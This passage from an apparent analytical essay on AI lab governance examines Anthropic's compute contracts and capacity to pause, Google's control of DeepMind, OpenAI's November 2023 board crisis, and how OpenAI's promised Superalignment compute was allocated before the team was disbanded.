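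Its contracts make that figure misleading. Anthropic reported spending commitments of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the payments due at $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The $249 billion is three and a half times the first year's payments, but only 55% of those due by the end of 2030 and 28% of the total.

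Anthropic will pay for much of the rest from revenue, so a halt matters mainly through its effect on sales. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Costs other than computing, stock awards and charitable donations came to about $18 billion a year. A rough calculation can assume that these costs stay level, that computing payments after the first year are spread evenly until the end of 2030, and that Anthropic neither borrows nor cancels anything.

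| Revenue after September 2026 | What happens to the $249 billion |
|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | About $8 billion remains at the end of 2030 |
| Falls by half | It runs out in the summer of 2029 |
| Stops completely | It runs out in late 2028 |

Anthropic could therefore hold back a model for several months without running out of money. It could survive about two years without selling anything, and no plausible safety delay would stop all sales for that long. In the earlier example of a board considering a halt, the chance that the money lasts would be close to 1 for a short halt, so directors would have little basis for refusing one on the grounds that the company might run out of cash.

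Anthropic's position is weaker over several years. Without growth, it would have almost nothing left by 2031, even if it spent nothing beyond the stated commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside the total. If even part of that came due before 2031, the small surplus would become a large shortfall.

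The company's customers have made no comparable promises. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone come to $276.2 billion. If a halt let a rival take the lead, Anthropic could permanently lose customers.

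Mowshowitz gives a more reassuring account, in which Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by late October, still held nearly all of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay for them if demand falls short.

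Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic chose most of this dependence. Its managers signed contracts for computing capacity years in advance to serve customers and train larger models. Each contract makes a long pause in 2029 more expensive, whatever managers then believe about the danger. A purchase of computing power may therefore limit Anthropic's future freedom to stop more than any other decision, though nobody in the company would normally call it a safety decision.

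### Which commitments Anthropic could cancel

AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The non-cancellable contracts include minimum payments of about $45 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $121 billion to Google. Sean explains that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

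Anthropic can end these three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The disclosed grounds do not include a decision to pause for safety.

These terms raise the cost of a halt, but they could also help safety researchers. If Anthropic stopped a product launch, it would still be paying for the chips reserved to serve the product. It could run safety experiments on some of them at almost no extra cost, but management would have to choose that over using them to train the next model.

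The agreements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, are easier to leave. They cover up to $120.5 billion of capacity into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company may cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel to save money during a long halt. But SpaceXAI could also cancel, and Musk's companies develop AI models that compete with Claude. Of Anthropic's disclosed contracts, these give a supplier the clearest way to withdraw computing power without proving that Anthropic did anything wrong.

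### Terms left out of the filings

Anthropic's listing made its finances far easier to study than OpenAI's, but the company removed the figures most useful for measuring pressure. Rijo found that the published contracts omit the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the units of capacity behind Amazon's, and the prices of chips. US rules allow a company to withhold details it treats as confidential and not material to investors. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how long Anthropic could delay a model before Google had the right to defer a payment.

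A relationship between two companies may appear in only one company's documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus did not name Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. The gap may only reflect different accounting methods, but it is a reason not to treat any single filing as complete.

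Contracts also don't show informal influence. Managers may adjust their plans simply because they expect to need the same supplier again. Suppliers have rights over when Anthropic receives money and what happens if it misses the rent, but Zinner rightly notes that having these rights does not prove a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Dario Amodei described this effect in a message to Anthropic's staff that Wired obtained in July 2025. He said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although the money would probably enrich dictators. He called "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that investors in the region could supply $100 billion or more, and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without them.

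Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money on national security grounds. Amodei still opposed putting large training centres in the Gulf, and he wanted investors there to have a purely financial stake. But he acknowledged that the prospect of their money in later rounds could give them "soft power" and make their other requests harder to resist. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without accepting such requests, and refusing any the investors made. The sovereign funds of Qatar and Abu Dhabi are now among its backers.

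The message is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for colleagues, not investors. It shows a chief executive giving up one of his own principles because he expected to need capital, before any investor had written a demand into a contract. But the principle was about who would profit from Anthropic, and the message does not show that he weakened a safety test or took computing power away from researchers. Since the listing, Anthropic also needs Gulf investment less than it did in 2025.

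### DeepMind and its single owner

DeepMind's founders sought safety terms before they sold the London laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google agreed to create an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that, under a document called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the ethics board would control DeepMind's AGI if the laboratory ever built it, even though Google owned the company. This would have made the board a mission guardian with authority over one technology. Google never announced who sat on the board.

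DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the company to Google. Afterwards they were Google employees and depended on it for salaries and computing power. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An agreement between a buyer and the people it is about to employ is hard to enforce, because the only people with a reason to complain would have to complain about their employer.

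DeepMind's founders sought more independence from Google for several years. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the laboratory's ethics. By then Google had paid for seven years of research and had little reason to give up control of the results, and DeepMind had no other source of money on that scale.

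In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, under DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The condition on military use has also weakened. TIME reported in 2024 that nearly 200 employees had signed a letter asking Google DeepMind's leaders to end military contracts, and in 2025 Google removed its own pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Google DeepMind now sets its safety policy through internal committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigned the review of plans for handling dangerous capabilities to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, and to a compliance council at Google. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. These people may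 have considerable real authority, particularly Legg and Hassabis, who would be hard to replace. But they all work for Google, whose chief executive can overrule them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company.

Google DeepMind has no lender to satisfy and no funding round to complete. Its owner, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so it could pay for a long delay to a Gemini model from its other businesses' earnings. But if Alphabet's management wants a model released, the laboratory's researchers can't turn to an outside investor, a second supplier or a trust for support.

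## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, which they had undisputed legal authority to do. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, had spent most of the days in between trying to get him reinstated. Elon Musk's lawsuit has since made public many of the participants' messages and sworn accounts, which show in some detail how people with no formal authority over the decision got the board to reverse it.

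### Six directors and a 52-page memo

Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and chair, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the board had become even less business-oriented since the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left in March.

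Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said this had not been feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He could then get four of the six votes, but only if all three independent directors joined him.

Toner and McCauley had their own reasons to doubt what Altman told them. They learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed", according to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Altman answered that the launch had been a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months.

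In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's account that Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever collected his complaints in a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three directors by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever trusted her and did not check her information with the colleagues it concerned.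 When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't checked, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal has to rely on whoever supplies the information. The board had in effect switched from relying on Altman to relying on Murati, and it could hardly make its case in public unless she was willing to support it.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the termination on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft therefore had slightly more warning than the one minute reported in early press accounts.

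In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for removing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Microsoft said it remained committed to "Mira and their team", O'Brien (2023) reported.

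By Saturday OpenAI's investors, led by Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital, were trying to bring Altman back, according to *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*, a Financial Times reconstruction in The Irish Times. That evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., through which Microsoft could support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

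Over the same weekend, OpenAI's directors spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever opposed the merger but testified that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger anyway, since its 2019 agreement with OpenAI gave it an effective veto.

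Some investors treated Altman's reinstatement on Sunday as almost certain. Murati had already rehired him during her brief time as interim chief executive, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). But the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

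By the end of Monday, 97% of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told the staff of Shear's appointment the night before, also signed.

OpenAI's executives had also warned the directors in person that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever told the lawyers that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

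On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and would face an investigation into the events. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Bret Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Sutskever later told the jury that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called it "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

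### Why the board gave in

Nobody who put pressure on the directors had the right to remove them. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors were a majority of the four who remained. They could have kept Shear and let the staff leave, and Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". They gave way soon afterwards, and the order of events is the best clue to why.

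Investors failed to persuade the board over the weekend. Microsoft and Thrive had been pressing for a reversal since at least Saturday, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had publicly offered to back any new company Altman started, but the board still appointed Shear. The staff letter came next, and the board settled within about a day of 97% of employees having signed it. The threat of mass resignation therefore probably influenced the board most, and Sutskever gave a similar reason for his own reversal. OpenAI rented its computers and had licensed its models to Microsoft, so without its researchers the directors would have had little left to govern.

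Microsoft's job offer probably mattered almost as much, because it made the threat easy to carry out. Employees who resign one at a time must each find work and guess whether the others will follow. Nadella offered to hire all of them at once, under the chief executive they wanted, and Microsoft had chips for them to use. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, an average of about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although individual amounts would have varied greatly.

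Microsoft did not start the revolt. Pachocki and others resigned before it had offered anything, and by Scott's account a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. But it is much less certain that 97% of the staff would have signed without other jobs to go to. Nadella testified that the offer was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for these people to join Microsoft's competitors.

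Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing power seems to have mattered little as a threat. None of the messages or testimony reported from the trial shows Microsoft threatening to cut OpenAI off, and Microsoft kept promising in public that the partnership would continue. Microsoft had no need to remind the directors how much OpenAI depended on that computing power, because they already knew.

The licence, by contrast, limited what Microsoft stood to lose. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about an interview in which Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had meant the technology, in which Microsoft would still have a stake if OpenAI imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. An ordinary investor that encouraged a walkout would wreck its own investment, but Microsoft could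 hire the staff and keep using the models they had built.

Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by Thrive, and The Irish Times put the company's value at more than $80 billion before the crisis. Few buyers would have paid that price for a company that had just lost its chief executive and its head of research. The sale therefore gave employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than just follow him to Microsoft. Its separate influence is the hardest to estimate, because employees who admired Altman and those who wanted to sell would have signed the same letter. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

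Altman did have employees' loyalty, and he and Brockman worked to strengthen it. McCauley testified that she had heard reports of the two men calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". But loyalty was not the only reason to sign the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed out of concern for safety, which might have led others to support the board. She testified that she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

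The directors made all of this worse by explaining so little. They never gave the staff or the investors an example of what Altman had done, and Nadella testified that he could not get one. That left Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, to tell employees on Saturday that there had been no malfeasance, only "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

Murati could have changed this. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the decision. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati had apparently told the board that she would stay on as interim chief executive only if it could "legitimize" the dismissal, but the board was counting on her to do that.

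Pressure from the staff was the only kind that the directors could have reduced by preparing better. A clear explanation, backed by Murati, might have divided the staff, which would have made Microsoft's offer far less threatening. The directors badly misjudged how likely the staff were to stay. Sutskever said that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

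### Whether the fight was over safety

Those who spoke for OpenAI that weekend rejected many observers' view that the crisis was a clash between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to sell it. Lightcap told employees that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. According to Fortune (2023), Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. A board that wanted to stop selling AI would probably not have appointed him on those terms.

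A special committee of the board, overseen by new directors Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of about a page but not the report itself. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the previous board and Altman, and found that the board had not acted over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, or its finances.

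One weakness of the review is that Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that restored Altman, which a finding in favour of their predecessors would have called into question. But WilmerHale accepted that the announcement of 17 November had given the board's reasons accurately and that the directors had acted within their discretion, though it added that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It mainly criticised the directors for acting hastily, giving key stakeholders no warning and giving Altman no chance to respond. Sutskever's testimony supports at least the criticism that they acted hastily.

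Taylor and Summers later made the finding sound broader than it was. Replying to criticism from Toner and McCauley in The Economist, they wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" required Altman's replacement, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. The published summary refers to product safety, security and the pace of development. It does not address whether the directors had worried that Altman would not tell them about a danger.

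The former directors described a similar worry under oath. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour by Altman involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described growing doubts that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review, but she described her own concerns as "completely management related".

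Other evidence suggests that safety played a larger part. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". He later suggested to employees that the dismissal had been necessary to make sure that OpenAI built AGI for everyone's benefit. Platformer noted reports that Sutskever had been infuriated earlier that month by OpenAI's release of customised chatbots, an early step towards AI agents. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". The directors were also willing to consider handing OpenAI to Anthropic's leaders, which suggests that they cared more about who developed the technology than about keeping their company independent.

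Some motives were more ordinary. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Scott told colleagues at Microsoft in an email of 19 November that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026).

These accounts are compatible if the fight was about oversight. No director has named a model that the board wanted to stop or a safety team that it wanted to enlarge. The directors wanted a chief executive whose reports they could believe, and at a nonprofit that exists to make sure AGI benefits humanity, many important reports concern safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that a board cannot accept false statements about a safety review even if the model turns out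 to be safe. The directors lost the ability to supervise Altman, which they would have needed to win a dispute over safety, so it is too simple to describe the outcome as a defeat on safety.

### How Microsoft helped choose the new directors

Nadella wanted changes to OpenAI's governance as well as Altman's return. "Surprises are bad," he said in a 20 November interview quoted in Jones (2023), *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*. The next day, Altman texted Microsoft executives to ask whom they would accept as directors. Musk's lawyers chose which messages to file, so the record is partial, but GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* identifies many of the candidates.

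| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft | Became a director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Nadella and Scott objected | No |
| Bing Gordon | Investor and former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, then Nadella objected | No |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" | Yes, in November 2023 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Yes, in March 2024 |
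| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great" | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith suggested her and Scott agreed | No |

Microsoft had more success opposing board candidates than proposing them. Its executives suggested at least eleven outsiders, and only Desmond-Hellmann joined the board, about four months later. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. He was protecting Microsoft's commercial position, and neither became a director. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts. Altman told the group he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

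Nadella said in court that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these conversations, and that the board could have ignored him. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. But during the crisis, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had both rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as "closer to a shadow veto". That seems fair for candidates with ties to Microsoft's rivals, but it overstates the company's power over other candidates.

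Altman did not appoint the new directors, but the messages also show that he negotiated over who they would be and put the final three names to Microsoft. He therefore helped choose the board that investigated him and then restored him to a directorship. That board also included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Smith warned Altman that his future "would be decided by Larry".

None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He saw the challenge as finding directors with enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

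In March 2024 the board reinstated Altman as a director and elected three others: Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Fidji Simo (the chief executive of Instacart). It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. But OpenAI had no director who specialised in AI safety until Zico Kolter joined later that year. Without such a director, a board must rely more on what managers tell it about a model's dangers, and the previous directors had lost their seats after deciding they could not rely on those reports.

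### What the case reveals about investors' power

Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup" and seize OpenAI's board, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. The May 2026 verdict is not evidence either way, because neither the jury nor the judge ruled on the merits. Both found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never had to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, while Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that they found for Microsoft because that claim was also late.

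The sworn testimony is more useful, but the witnesses had their own interests. Nadella was defending his company. Murati and Sutskever now run competitors of OpenAI. When Sutskever testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

The trial produced good evidence that Microsoft influenced OpenAI's commercial plans before the crisis. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue for Microsoft to keep investing. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella whether he had a preference about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". A company that pursues a sales target to secure its next investment may give less attention to safety research, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. But none of this testimony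 shows that a particular safety project suffered.

No reported exhibit or testimony shows Microsoft ordering OpenAI to release a model, skip a test or cut a safety team. *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (TBPN Digest, 2025), which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that the directors learned Altman had not told them about a Microsoft test in India. That is evidence about Altman's candour more than about Microsoft's control over safety. At most, the evidence shows that Microsoft had an indirect influence, because it helped restore a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted and select directors without regard to their knowledge of safety.

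Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, judged that Microsoft had done well out of the crisis. It kept OpenAI as a partner and never had to spend the $25 billion. But it could not get Altman back while it relied mainly on investor pressure, and succeeded only when almost all the staff wanted the same thing. One case cannot show whether Microsoft would have prevailed against a board that its researchers supported, or whether the researchers would have prevailed without Microsoft's offer.

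The dismissal of a popular chief executive is also a poor guide to ordinary safety decisions. If a board holds back a model for a month, the chief executive keeps his job, and the employees keep their colleagues and most of the value of their shares. Employees would have much less reason to revolt, and an investor would have no walkout to support. Kolter says the delays his committee has requested since the dismissal met no resistance.

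## What safety teams were promised and what they received

Four months before he voted to dismiss Altman, Ilya Sutskever agreed to lead a new safety team at OpenAI with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI asked the team, called Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and publicly promised it a large amount of computing power. It disbanded the team ten months later. The dispute in between shows unusually clearly how an AI company divides its chips.

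### The promise of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of alignment within four years. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, test it thoroughly, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute" (computing power) to help align its more capable successors. This plan was unlikely to succeed with small experiments alone.

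OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike shortened this on Twitter to "20% of compute" and called it "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The omitted phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its supply was about to become much larger.

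Other parts of the wording were vague. "Secured" might cover only chips already running, or also capacity a supplier had agreed to deliver later. The opening lines assigned the 20% to the new team's effort, but a later passage assigned it to the whole problem of aligning superintelligence and added that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". Most people, including some close to the company, thought the full amount was for Superalignment. Under the broader wording, OpenAI could also have counted alignment work done by its product teams. OpenAI gave no yearly figures and named nobody to check whether it kept the commitment.

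### How much 20% could mean

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The table illustrates these possibilities with invented figures. It assumes that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provides 100 units a year, and that the company's total computing power doubles annually.

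| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of everything, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| OpenAI's total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 | 100% |

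Safety researchers would get 300 units of compute if their share kept pace with OpenAI's growth, 15 times as much as under the two lowest interpretations of the promise. People who heard only "20% of compute" would probably have expected 300 units, but OpenAI's actual wording supports a promise of at most 80.

If total computing power multiplies by *g* each year, a fixed amount that starts at 20% of the total is 20%/*g*ⁿ⁻¹ of it in year *n*. By the fourth year, that is 2.5% with annual doubling and 0.7% with annual tripling. OpenAI's actual growth was fast. In October 2025 it announced a single deal with the chip maker AMD for roughly six gigawatts of computing power, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate, according to Goldman (2025).

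A fixed amount of compute can be enough, because researchers can study many problems on small models. But the Superalignment plan involved using AI to align more capable AI, so the work would presumably have needed more compute as OpenAI's models grew.

The team lasted less than a year, so what it received can only be compared with what was due in the first year. All of Kahn's sources said it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company therefore fell well short of the promise most people thought it had made. It is harder to say whether it broke the literal promise. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, very little would have been enough in the first, and nobody could have proved a breach before July 2027. When US senators asked in 2024 whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, the company did not clarify what it had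 promised.

Kydland and Prescott's problem of time inconsistency fits this case well. OpenAI got much of the benefit of its promise immediately, since the same announcement invited machine learning researchers to apply to join the team. Most of the cost of keeping the promise would have come later.

### Who refused the requests

OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and between budgets researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team got far less than the promised share in the quarterly budgets and that managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about these decisions, and Mira Murati and others took part in making them.

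The team did publish research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research had become increasingly hard to do. Because he also objected to what OpenAI's leaders considered important, more computing power might not have kept him.

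Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Without him, these sources said, the team had nobody with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share. A sixth source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team began with a poor allocation and then lost its best advocate.

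If so, a research leader's authority over resources depended heavily on his relationship with the chief executive. Sutskever was a co-founder, a director and the chief scientist, and the company had made a public promise to his team, but none of this protected the team after he lost a dispute over a different issue.

These accounts warrant caution because Kahn's sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not answer his request for comment. People close to one team know which of its requests managers turned down, but may not know how often managers turned down requests from other teams. If OpenAI rejected most flex requests from every team, the refusals would be weak evidence of bias against safety, but they would still be evidence that the company had not set aside the promised amount.

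### What happened to the teams

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones.

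Three later reorganisations affected teams doing related work. Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team and, when he left, announced in his newsletter that it was being disbanded. TechCrunch reported that the Model Behavior team had been merged with another team, and Platformer reported that the Mission Alignment team had been disbanded.

| Team | Its work | What OpenAI did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
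| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Disbanded it in May 2024 | The work would continue within broader research |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Disbanded it in October 2024 | Brundage was leaving to do independent policy research, which OpenAI said it supported |
| Model Behavior | Shaping how models treat users, including how much they flatter them | Merged it into a larger training team in 2025 | The work belonged closer to core model development |
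| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Disbanded it in February 2026 | Routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |

Moving safety researchers into the teams that build models can be a good idea. They see problems earlier and work beside the people who can fix them. A separate team may write excellent papers that product managers don't read. But it also has a budget that people can compare with what was promised, and a leader responsible for objecting when that budget is too small. After May 2024 it became much harder to establish how much computing power OpenAI was devoting to superalignment, or whether the amount had risen or fallen.

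Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports keeping safety teams separate. A safety researcher who joins a group with a launch date will probably spend more time on faults that could delay the launch and less on dangers that may not appear for years.

The list is weaker evidence about total spending. Mission Alignment had only six or seven people and did little work that needed chips, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about technical safety research from its closure. Closures also attract more coverage than new hires within existing teams. The loss of experienced people is easier to establish. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who left after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder.

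### Counting published papers

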